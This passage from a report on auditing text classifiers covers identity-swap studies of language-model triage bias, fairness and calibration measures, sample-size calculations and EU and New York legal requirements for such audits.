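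The researchers also drew the models' attention to the most predictive feature, which was the best housing the client had reached before 2019. They measured fairness by taking the clients who really reached each level and comparing the share the model got right in each race or gender group with the share for everyone:

| Model and input | Accuracy | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
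| Conventional model, no notes | 61.2% | 7.1 | 17.4 |
| Smaller language model, not trained on the task | 33.1% | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| … with top feature | 61.5% | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| … with summaries | 47.0% | 4.4 | 12.5 |
| … with both | 59.7% | 3.2 | 15.5 |
| Larger language model, trained on the task | 70.2% | 7.1 | 20.9 |
| … with top feature | 69.7% | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| … with summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 | 9.7 |
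| … with both | 68.6% | 6.0 | 47.0 |

Emphasising the top feature made the smaller model far more accurate but widened its gaps. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou suspect that earlier placements reflect unequal access to housing. In the larger model, emphasising the same feature narrowed the gaps without summaries but widened them when summaries were included. Summaries alone greatly reduced the larger model's gaps and slightly lowered its accuracy. The effect of a readable feature on fairness therefore depended on the model and its other inputs, and nobody could have predicted it from the feature's definition.

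These gaps are very uncertain. The researchers reserved 15% of the clients, about 70 people, for testing. With roughly four men for every woman, only about 14 of them would be women, spread over four housing levels. One woman's prediction could easily change a group's rate by 25 points, so the 47-point gap may come from a few people.

The target is also a poor measure of need. It records the housing people obtained, so a service that prioritised clients with high predicted placements would favour those the housing system already served well. The notes were short and heavily redacted, and longer notes could reveal more about a client's race or gender. When the researchers asked the models for reasons, the answers never included race or gender, but the models may still have relied on them.

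### Changing only the patient's identity

Researchers have also tested triage with identity swaps, which change the description of the patient but none of the clinical details. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected 1.7 million answers. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models sometimes changed their recommendations when only the patient's background changed.

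*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-5 on 500 cases and found that the newer model did no better. GPT-5 rated several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended a mental-health assessment in every case, whereas the older GPT-4o did so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. When places are limited, rating some patients as more urgent pushes others back.

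The direction of bias also varies between models. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 205 real emergency cases by combining two sexes and six racial groups. On a scale where 1 is most urgent, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men 3.05. Five of the seven models showed a statistically significant effect of sex, race or both, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed none. White men often received the lowest priority, the opposite of the disparities usually found in healthcare.

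A study that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool with 960 prompts. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The data are compatible with a true difference from about −8 to +14 percentage points. In the same test, the tool underrated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases, although those cases came from only two scenarios, and most of the errors concerned one patient with asthma.

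### Three fairness measures on the same models

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) compared several kinds of fairness in five language models. They turned records from a Boston emergency department into short case descriptions and made 9,346 pairs in which only the patient's gender and first name differed. The models assigned each case an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

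| Model | Pairs with different levels | Same, with identity hidden | Woman rated less urgent, per man rated less urgent | Gap in share rated 1 or 2 (points) | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
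| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 means that the woman got the less urgent level in about 8.2% of all pairs and the man in 3.8%. The imbalance was much larger for chest pain, where the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

Young and Matthews treat a model as sensitive to gender if it gives different levels in more than 5% of pairs, but many of these differences may be random. Removing the patient's name, age and gender should have made the two descriptions in a pair identical, yet DeepSeek still gave different levels in 11.9% of pairs and Nemotron in 63.5%. Nemotron would make the order of the queue partly random, which is different from gender bias. The ratio is better evidence of bias, because random changes should favour men and women equally often. DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.00 without the identifying details, so its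 bias against women was probably real.

The calibration gap is the largest difference, at any one assigned level, between how often men and women were admitted to hospital, transferred or died. DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women but tied for the smallest calibration gap.

This can happen because moving a few borderline patients barely changes the average at each level. Suppose 1,000 women at level 3 have an admission rate of 43%. If the model wrongly adds 100 women whose admission rate is 50%, the rate at level 3 rises only to 43.6%. The study's design may also have narrowed the gaps. If the calculation included the swapped copies, it counted each hospital stay once for a woman and once for a man, which would bring the two rates closer together. Admission is also an imperfect target, since hospital staff decide whom to admit.

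Prompts meant to remove bias had mixed results. Telling the models to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10, but it raised the share of pairs with different levels from 13% to 34% for Mistral and from 10% to 38% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that share in four of the five models, whereas Lee, Shang and colleagues found that such reasoning reduced bias. Operators would have to test each prompt with the model they intend to use.

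Researchers can also use identity swaps to study human decisions. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a language model to imitate the triage decisions recorded at a French hospital, then swapped the patients' gender. In its main result, which Young and Matthews cite, the same case received a less severe rating about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman. According to the French study, conclusions about bedside care would need further checks, such as having clinicians triage the cases again without knowing the patient's gender.

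### When a difference is medically justified

Identity-swap studies usually count any change as bias, but some changes are medically justified. Sudden abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman could be an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency. Young and Matthews therefore left sex-linked complaints out of their pairs. Lee, Shang and colleagues assumed that sex and race should not change the urgency because the US triage guidelines have no separate rules for them, but they acknowledge that sex especially can matter.

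A change in score is justified if patients from the two groups who send otherwise identical messages differ in their chance of needing urgent care. Suppose 6% of women and 2% of men who describe the same pain need surgery that day. A well-calibrated classifier should give the women higher scores, but it would then wrongly fail an identity-swap test for fairness. The test can't show whether the change is justified, because the swapped patient doesn't exist and so has no outcome to check. Researchers need to compare the outcomes of real men and women who sent similar messages, using an outcome that measures need equally well in both groups.

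Some results are hard to defend even without such data. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in every case, so the patient's complaint made no difference to that recommendation. This is hard to justify even though LGBTQIA+ patients might have a higher average risk of mental illness, which could support more frequent screening.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* found a similar weakness in OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature. Across 100 emergency cases and 20 patient labels, the tool was consistent on triage, tests and treatment but not on mental-health screening. The study describes the consistent decisions as codified, so written protocols may leave less room for bias, but it did not test this.

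Hiding the patient's identity would remove justified differences along with unjustified ones, and some unjustified ones might remain because other details can reveal a person's background. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such details and found that they led to discriminatory triage decisions.

### Crisis messages and other inboxes

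Most of these models have no named features. *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* (Grimland, Liberman and colleagues, 2025) describes a readable classifier that does, built from 17,564 chats with an Israeli crisis helpline. The classifier counts phrases in 20 categories, such as hopelessness and loneliness, and combines the counts in a weighted sum. It predicts whether the person explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts, as happened in 17.5% of chats. Psychologists reviewed 600 of the helpline's labels, and kappa for the labels was 0.73. The feature values are also reproducible, because a program matches the phrases.

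Over all chats, the classifier passed a statistical test of calibration that compares predicted and observed numbers of positive cases at different levels of risk. But it found only 48.4% of the chats with suicidal thoughts, and 72.8% of its flags were correct. At the helpline's base rate of 175 such chats in every 1,000, it would find about 85, miss 90 and wrongly flag about 32 others.

Grimland and colleagues found that different features predicted risk in different groups. For example, loneliness was a significant predictor among women but not among men. They did not report error rates or calibration by gender or age, so it is unclear whether the classifier misses more people in some groups. If men are less likely to state suicidal thoughts openly, some men in danger are labeled as negative cases, and an audit based on these labels would not find them.

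Readable features did reveal one possible problem. Among people aged 21 to 40, mentioning an LGBTQ identity multiplied the predicted odds of risk by 0.59 for each unit of the feature. One more unit would reduce a predicted risk of 50% to 37%. Grimland and colleagues explain that nearly everyone who contacts the helpline is distressed, and that this feature may indicate distress more than suicidal thoughts. The association may be accurate for the helpline as a whole, but a service that ranked chats by this score would move some LGBTQ people down the queue. An auditor can see the weight and check what happens to those people, which would be harder with an opaque model.

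Some studies of mental-health text do compare errors between groups. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025), one version of a classifier that detects anxiety in children's medical notes had an error rate for girls 1.33 times that for boys. Errors can also depend on details unrelated to group membership. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health prompts about a patient who had thought about taking pills. It showed a crisis-line message in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal test results.

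Waiting time is a more direct measure of harm in a queue, but few studies report it by group. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a crisis-message detector that a mental-health company deployed. The researchers recorded when each patient sent a message, when the detector flagged it and when a specialist reviewed it. They also checked the detector's performance separately for patients aged 18 to 21, who may use different slang. Comparing the recorded times between groups would show whether one group waits longer for help.

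For patient inboxes, a brief analysis by Gatto and colleagues shows that performance varies with age and gender, but they leave a detailed study of bias to future work. *AI Triage in Primary Care* notes that evaluations rarely account for dialect or limited English, and that numerical evidence on disadvantaged groups is sparse. Evidence on complaint triage is weaker still, since Wang, Xu and Yang do not compare groups in their results on consumer complaints.

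None of these studies tests the same triage classifier for all three of agreement on features, error rates by group and calibration by group. Young and Matthews measured fairness and calibration, but their models have no defined features, and their kappa measures agreement between a model's triage levels and nurses' rather than between annotators. Grimland and colleagues had readable features, reliable labels and an overall calibration test, so they could fill much of the gap by reporting errors and calibration for each gender and age group in their existing data.

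## An audit that covers interpretability, fairness and calibration

An operator can use one labelled sample of its own texts to check a classifier's features, error rates and calibration. Preparing the sample takes most of the effort, because small groups and poor labels can hide a real problem or suggest a false one.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tests an audit procedure on simulated patient records with known disparities. The paper points out that an audit may find nothing because there is no disparity, because the auditor examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small for the test to detect anything. Auditors therefore have to report what they could have detected as well as what they found.

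### Choosing the main measure

Before collecting any texts, the auditor writes down the decision the score leads to, the threshold in use, the harm from each kind of error, the groups to compare and how large a gap would require action. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily pick whichever measure looks best.

Roy and colleagues choose the measure based on the harm each kind of error causes. Some hospitals use a score to decide which patients get extra support after discharge. Sending a patient home without needed help is worse than wasting a nurse's visit, so the false negative rate matters most. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a missed case can be fatal, but too many false alarms lead staff to ignore the real ones. Roy and colleagues therefore compare the share of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. On a forum that removes posts automatically,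 the false positive rate would matter most.

The auditor also states whether each group is defined by the people a text mentions or by the people who wrote it. A text can count towards several groups, and towards their combination if enough texts share that combination.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor draws a random sample of the texts the classifier recently received, including those it did not flag. Labeling only the flagged texts would show how many flags are correct, but the false positive and false negative rates also depend on the unflagged texts.

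An audit usually needs to sample a larger share of texts from small groups. Suppose a forum receives 100,000 comments a month, 2,000 of them from members of group B. The auditor samples 1,200 of B's comments and one in 20 of the others (4,900). If the classifier flags 30% of B's harmless comments and 5% of the others', and toxic comments are equally common in both groups, the false positive rate over the whole sample is 9.9%. The forum's actual rate is 5.5%, because B writes 2% of its comments but makes up about 20% of the sample.

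To recover the real rate, the auditor weights each comment by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the others' comments get a weight of 20 and B's get 1.67. Rates within B need no weights as long as the extra comments are a random sample of B's comments. Comments found by searching for slurs or heated topics would not be typical of B's.

Many operators don't know which group each user belongs to. They can ask a random sample of users, although the people who answer may differ from those who refuse. Some can link texts to existing records, as Basu and colleagues did with Medicaid enrolment data. Guessing from names or writing style is easier, but wrong guesses make gaps between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and guessing puts 20% of each in the wrong one, actual false positive rates of 5% and 30% would appear as 10% and 25%.

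EU law gives special protection to data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Providers of high-risk AI systems could already use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. They may use the data only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A moderation platform now has a clearer legal basis for using such data to audit its classifier for each group, but it still has to obtain the data.

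### How many texts to label

To estimate a rate p within a margin d with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

texts. For a false positive rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 456, or about 460 harmless texts per group.

Comparing two groups takes more texts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

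The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 8% takes about 1,055 harmless texts per group.

False negative rates are more expensive to measure because toxic or urgent texts are rare:

| Goal | Texts needed per group | Random texts per group if 8% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a false positive rate of 5% within 2 points | 460 harmless | 500 |
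| Detect false positive rates of 5% and 8% | 1,055 harmless | 1,150 |
| Estimate a false negative rate of 20% within 5 points | 250 toxic | 3,100 |
| Detect false negative rates of 20% and 30% | 290 toxic | 3,600 |

The auditor could find toxic texts faster by sampling more of the high-scoring texts and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But the sample still needs plenty of low-scoring texts, because they include the toxic texts the classifier missed.

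An audit with 100 harmless texts per group could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if the rate reached about 17%. Surana set a minimum of 50 comments per group, and a rate of 5% measured on 50 texts has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Choosing between very different models takes fewer texts. In Hu's benchmark, about 100 texts from each of the seven collections were enough to rank the models by a combined accuracy score and to identify each model's more common type of error. Ranking them by calibration took about 150.

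These formulas treat every text as independent, but the classifier may make the same mistake on everything one person writes. Suppose 1,055 comments come from about 106 people who wrote ten each, and the correlation between errors on the same person's comments is 0.2. The sample then contains as much information as 1,055 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 377 independent comments, so an auditor should count authors as well as texts.

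### Collecting fresh labels

Several annotators label each text without seeing the classifier's score. They should include members of the groups whose texts the audit covers. The auditor keeps every individual answer, reports kappa within each group and checks whether members and non-members reach different majority labels. If half the texts have a feature and two annotators label them, a kappa of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.10 with 200 texts and 0.28 with 25.

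Small labelling errors can greatly distort a false negative rate. Suppose 80 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and a classifier misses 16 of them and flags 5% of the 920 harmless ones. If annotators mistakenly label 2% of the harmless comments toxic, about 18 more comments count as toxic, and the classifier leaves about 17 of those unflagged. The false negative rate appears to be 34% instead of 20%. If annotators made this mistake for only one group, the audit would report a large gap between groups that doesn't exist.

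Errors that annotators share with the classifier have the opposite effect. On the invented forum, the classifier flags 240 harmless comments from B because they contain swear words. If the annotators also label half of them toxic, B's measured false positive rate falls from 30% to 18%. The best protection against this mistake is annotators who recognise friendly swearing. More labels from people who don't recognise it would not fix the problem.

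When members and non-members disagree about what counts as toxic, the auditor can report the error rates under each set of labels, because a gap that appears under both is much harder to dismiss.

### Testing the features

For a classifier with named features, the auditor has people apply each feature's definition to texts from every group. The 0.70 threshold that Wang, Xu and Yang used is a reasonable starting point, applied within each group. Agreement between language models can't replace this step, because Wang, Xu and Yang found that models agreed with each other much more than people did on some features. If a model supplies the feature values, the auditor also compares them with people's answers in each group.

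The auditor computes each feature's correlation with the target label on texts where the label occurs at its real base rate, and reads the feature definitions to catch restatements of the label that the correlation misses.

A feature's correlation with group membership is most informative when measured among texts with the same label. On the invented forum, "contains a word on list L" has a correlation of 0.22 with group membership over all comments. The correlation is 0.33 among harmless comments and 0 among toxic ones, so the feature affects the two groups' harmless comments differently. If the groups differed only in that B wrote more toxic comments, the overall correlation could be high even though the correlation within each label was 0.

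A feature that fails this test may still be harmless if the classifier gives it very little weight. Several features that each pass may still identify a group when combined. The auditor can check for this by training a small model to predict each text's group from all the features.

An opaque classifier has no definitions to test, although word-level explanations can help an auditor choose texts to read closely. Outsiders sometimes don't know what a classifier's labels mean. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a label's meaning by generating many sentences and finding the range that receive it. The method needs only the labels a classifier returns. An auditor with the same access could measure error rates but not calibration, which requires scores.

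### Measuring error rates

The auditor measures both error rates for each group at the threshold the operator uses and reports them with confidence intervals and the number of texts. If the classifier orders a queue, the auditor also measures waiting times.

A test can detect smaller gaps when groups are larger, so which gaps are statistically significant depends partly on group size. Roy and colleagues compared 15 patient characteristics, such as income and insurance, across 16 simulated diseases. The number of diseases in which a characteristic showed a significant gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest gap the test could detect. An auditor should therefore report that smallest detectable gap beside every result, especially when the result is not significant.

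Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Comparing two error rates for each of eight groups with those for the rest of the texts takes 16 tests. If no gaps exist and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 16, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps this chance to at most 5% but raises the required sample from 1,055 to about 1,940 harmless texts per group.

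Roy and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit reports. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. The largest p-value below its limit counts as a finding, along with all the smaller ones. For p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three count. Under the Bonferroni correction, only the first would. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening if the auditor then confirms the findings on new texts.

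### Measuring calibration by group

A good first check is the mean score minus the true share of toxic texts in each group. Unlike expected calibration error (ECE), this difference needs no bins and isn't biased upward by chance. On the invented forum, where ECE was the same in both groups, the difference is −0.05 in A and +0.05 in B. Errors at different scores can still cancel within a group, so the auditor also needs ECE or a plot of each bin.

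Small samples inflate ECE, so the auditor should compare groups at equal sample sizes. If the audit has 5,000 texts from A and 500 from B, the auditor repeatedly draws 500 of A's texts, computes the ECE of each draw and checks whether B's ECE falls outside the range of those values.

Binning can also distort the measured calibration error when many texts have the same score, as happens in a classifier with a few yes-or-no features. Suppose 100 comments all score 0.50 and half of them are toxic, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. If a program splits them into two equal bins in file order and the toxic ones come first, it computes an ECE of 0.50. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) found this kind of problem in an audit of deepfake detectors. With an estimator that handled ties correctly, the measured calibration error of every subgroup fell by a factor of two to four.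 The audit covered only 70 people, too few to detect gaps of the size that remained.

Roy and colleagues compute ECE with bins of equal width and again with bins that hold equal numbers of patients, to check whether the choice of bins changes the conclusion. They also report the largest error in any single bin, because an average can hide a large error in one range of scores. This maximum is very noisy when a bin contains few texts.

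### Multicalibration

Calibrating A and B separately is simple because nobody belongs to both. Real groups overlap, and a comment might be by a woman, about religion and in dialect. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires the scores to be accurate within every group on a long list, including overlapping ones. For every group S on the list and every score v,

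|average of (y − v) over texts in S with score v| ≤ α

Here y is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one, and α is the tolerance. Combinations of a group and a score that contain very few texts don't count.

An algorithm can achieve this by repeated correction. It looks for texts in one group with the same score whose average error exceeds α, shifts their scores by that error, and searches again. Correcting one group may make an overlapping group less well calibrated, but each shift lowers the mean squared error by at least α² times the share of texts it affects, so the process has to end. On the invented forum, if A and B were the only groups listed, it would produce the same scores as calibrating each group separately.

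Those scores left the groups with different error rates, so an audit that uses multicalibration still needs to compare the groups' errors. The list of groups can include only those that a program can identify from the available data, and a longer list requires more labelled texts.

### Finding miscalibrated texts without a list

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar developed a method in May 2026 that needs no list of groups. It starts from each text's residual, which is the true label minus the score. A toxic comment with a score of 0.70 has a residual of +0.30, and a harmless one with the same score has −0.70. A single residual says little, because even perfect scores leave large residuals. The method therefore estimates

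δ(x) = weighted average of the residuals of texts similar to x

where more similar texts get more weight. A negative δ means that the scores are too high for texts like x.

The difficulty is deciding which texts are similar. The method trains a small neural network to arrange texts so that the residuals of neighbouring texts don't cancel out. A penalty stops the network from isolating each text, because isolation would make ordinary chance look like a large error. The researchers then measure calibration in the resulting regions, using texts left out of the training.

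On artificial data with three clusters, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested 12 language models on four datasets covering exam questions and people's preferences between two replies. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. These regions contained 41% of the test texts on average. None of the datasets involved moderation or triage.

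The method doesn't explain why a region is miscalibrated. An auditor would have to read the texts in it, notice, for example, that many are in one dialect, and test that explanation on new texts. The search also can't find every unfair score. If men and women describe stomach pain in the same words but differ in how often they need surgery, their messages end up in the same region, so the search can't separate the two groups.

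To check first whether any group is miscalibrated, an auditor could use a test by Feng and colleagues (2023), which *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* applied to skin cancer images. The auditor uses one part of the data to train models that predict the true rate for each case, and the other part to test whether the scores of at least one group are off by more than a chosen tolerance. The auditor can then rank the variables to see which groups may be responsible.

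### Identity swaps

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues measure the effect of an identity swap by comparing a comment's score with the average score of its copies about other groups. If a comment scores 0.60 and two copies score 0.40 and 0.50, the change is |0.60 − 0.45| = 0.15. Averaging can hide changes in opposite directions, because copies that score 0.40 and 0.80 would give a change of 0. An auditor should therefore also report the largest difference between each comment's score and that of any single copy.

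Some language models give different answers to identical texts, so the auditor needs to measure that variation first by scoring unchanged copies, then subtract it. Someone also has to remove pairs in which the swap changes the meaning or the medical facts. Testing dialect requires separate pairs written by people who speak it.

### Functional tests

HateCheck, an English test suite from 2021, consists of short texts that each test one ability, such as recognising a threat or leaving a harmless mention of a group alone. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, adapted it to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Their procedure is a useful model for an operator who needs tests in another language:

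1. Local experts choose the groups to cover, guided by each country's laws.
2. Translators adapt 655 templates, such as "We respect {group}", for 22 functional tests.
3. A program fills in the names of the groups.
4. Three native speakers label each resulting text.

The suite pairs hateful texts with harmless ones that look similar, such as texts that swear at an object or quote hate speech to condemn it. Native speakers checked 16,415 texts, and Ng and colleagues kept the 13,579 that sounded natural and that all three annotators labelled as intended.

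Testing abilities separately can reveal faults that identity swaps miss. According to *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), a Llama 3 model misclassified only 8% of HateCheck's neutral statements about groups, but 94% of the replies that quoted hate speech to oppose it and 71% of the reclaimed slurs. A Mistral model misclassified 77% of the opposing replies, and Flan-T5 85%. An auditor who tested only neutral sentences would have thought Llama handled mentions of groups reasonably well.

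Functional tests can prove that a classifier has a weakness, but they can't estimate how often it causes errors on a platform. They also exclude ambiguous texts by design, and developers can train their models on public tests.

### Checking decisions after human review

If people review the flags, the auditor has to repeat the comparison using the reviewers' final decisions. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of A's harmless comments and 30% of B's, and reviewers restore 80% of A's flagged comments but only half of B's because they misread the dialect. The final false positive rates are 1% and 15%. Review has narrowed the gap from 25 to 14 percentage points, but B's rate has gone from six times A's to 15 times.

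Successful appeals are a poor substitute for this check, since many users never appeal. The operator can hide the classifier's score in a random share of cases to find out whether it influences the reviewers. The auditor should also sample texts that never reached a reviewer, because some classifiers make many of their mistakes with high confidence.

### Repeating the audit

A new model, prompt, policy or user population can invalidate old audit results. A new definition of toxicity requires new labels. Sites that replace Perspective API when it closes will need to audit the new classifier, even if they keep the same threshold.

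Between full audits, an operator can track a gap with a method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time. If a gap of 3 percentage points is normal and 1 point of variation is acceptable, the monthly update is

new total = max(0, old total + gap − 4)

If the gap rises to 7 points and stays there, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so an alarm set for totals above 6 goes off in the third month.

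The alarm level is hard to choose. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, false alarms and missed changes depended far more on which random group of patients was generated than on the disease, and a level that worked for one group did not work for another. Operators would have to set the level using their own past data and treat an alarm as a reason to run a new audit, not as proof that a gap has widened.

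### Which test answers which question

| Test | Property it can support or refute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa by subgroup | People apply a feature's definition alike in each group | Whether their answers are right |
| Correlation with the label | The feature's values do not duplicate the label | Whether the definition restates the label |
| Correlation with group, among texts with the same label | The feature alone carries little group information | Combinations of features, and the weight each one gets |
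| Error rates at the deployed threshold | Equal error rates | Whether scores are accurate probabilities |
| Calibration by subgroup | Scores are accurate in the groups tested | Error rates and groups not tested |
| Search for miscalibrated regions | Calibration holds across different kinds of text | Causes, and groups that write alike |
| Identity swaps | Scores do not depend on the group named | Dialect, and error rates on real texts |
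| Functional tests | The classifier handles specific kinds of text | How common those texts are |
| Final decisions after review | Equal error rates in practice | Whether people or the classifier caused a gap |

For most of these tests, a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. If the classifier always flags one kind of harmless text, that proves it has a fault. But a small measured gap between groups supports fairness only if the sample was large enough to detect a larger gap.

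### When criteria conflict

Equal error rates and calibration usually can't both hold when base rates differ between groups, so the operator has to decide which to prioritize. Improving one may barely improve the other. Roy and colleagues tested two repairs in 48 simulated runs and measured the larger of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. Choosing a separate threshold for each group reduced this gap in every run, by an average of 28.5 percentage points. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group improved calibration more, but it reduced the gap in only 19 runs.

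Separate thresholds may work less well outside a simulation. They barely helped Surana's toxicity classifier. They also require the operator to know each person's group at the time of the decision, and the law may forbid using that information.

Minimising the gap in error rates between groups can be a poor goal on its own. If one classifier wrongly flags 2% of group A's harmless comments and 6% of group B's, and another wrongly flags 7% in both groups, the second closes the gap but is worse for both groups. An operator can avoid this by setting a maximum error rate for every group as well as a maximum gap. For example, a forum might require a false positive rate below 5% in every group, a gap below 2 percentage points, and mean scores within 0.05 of the true share of toxic comments.

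If no available classifier meets the limits, the operator can stop removing posts automatically and use the scores only to suggest posts for review. People from the affected groups should help set the limits, because the data can't determine how many wrongly removed posts are as bad as one missed threat.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires part of such an audit for content moderation. Under Article 15, all but small companies must publish yearly reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language. They must also assess risks such as discrimination and pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance.

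A breakdown by language could reveal a gap like the one between German and English in Perspective's scores, but not gaps between dialects or groups within a language. The Act also doesn't require platforms to measure calibration or the clarity of features. The error rate a platform reports depends on how it calculates it. If 1,000 of 10,000 removals were wrong but users successfully appealed only 50, a rate based on appeals would be 0.5% instead of 10%, and it wouldn't count harmful posts that stayed up.

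The EU's AI Act classifies systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk. Its rules for them will apply from December 2, 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which could include some medical devices, follow on August 2, 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was available.

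Under the Act, providers of these systems will have to look for and reduce harmful bias in their data, state how accurate their systems are and, where appropriate, report performance for specific groups. People affected by certain decisions will be able to ask for an explanation, which readable features could help provide. But the Act sets no limit on gaps in error rates and requires neither calibration by group nor agreement between annotators. Future standards could be more specific. A tool that sorts a doctor's routine messages probably falls outside the emergency triage category, and ordinary content moderation isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

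New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower. It covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, such as a classifier that ranks CVs, and requires a yearly independent bias audit. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.80. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

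The impact ratio calculation doesn't use true labels, so it cannot measure error rates or calibration, and it doesn't use features either. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 200 of them qualified, and a tool selects 200 from each group. In the first group, 160 of the selected applicants are qualified. In the second, the tool chooses at random, so only about 40 are. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0, even though the tool misses 20% of the qualified applicants in the first group and about 80% in the second.
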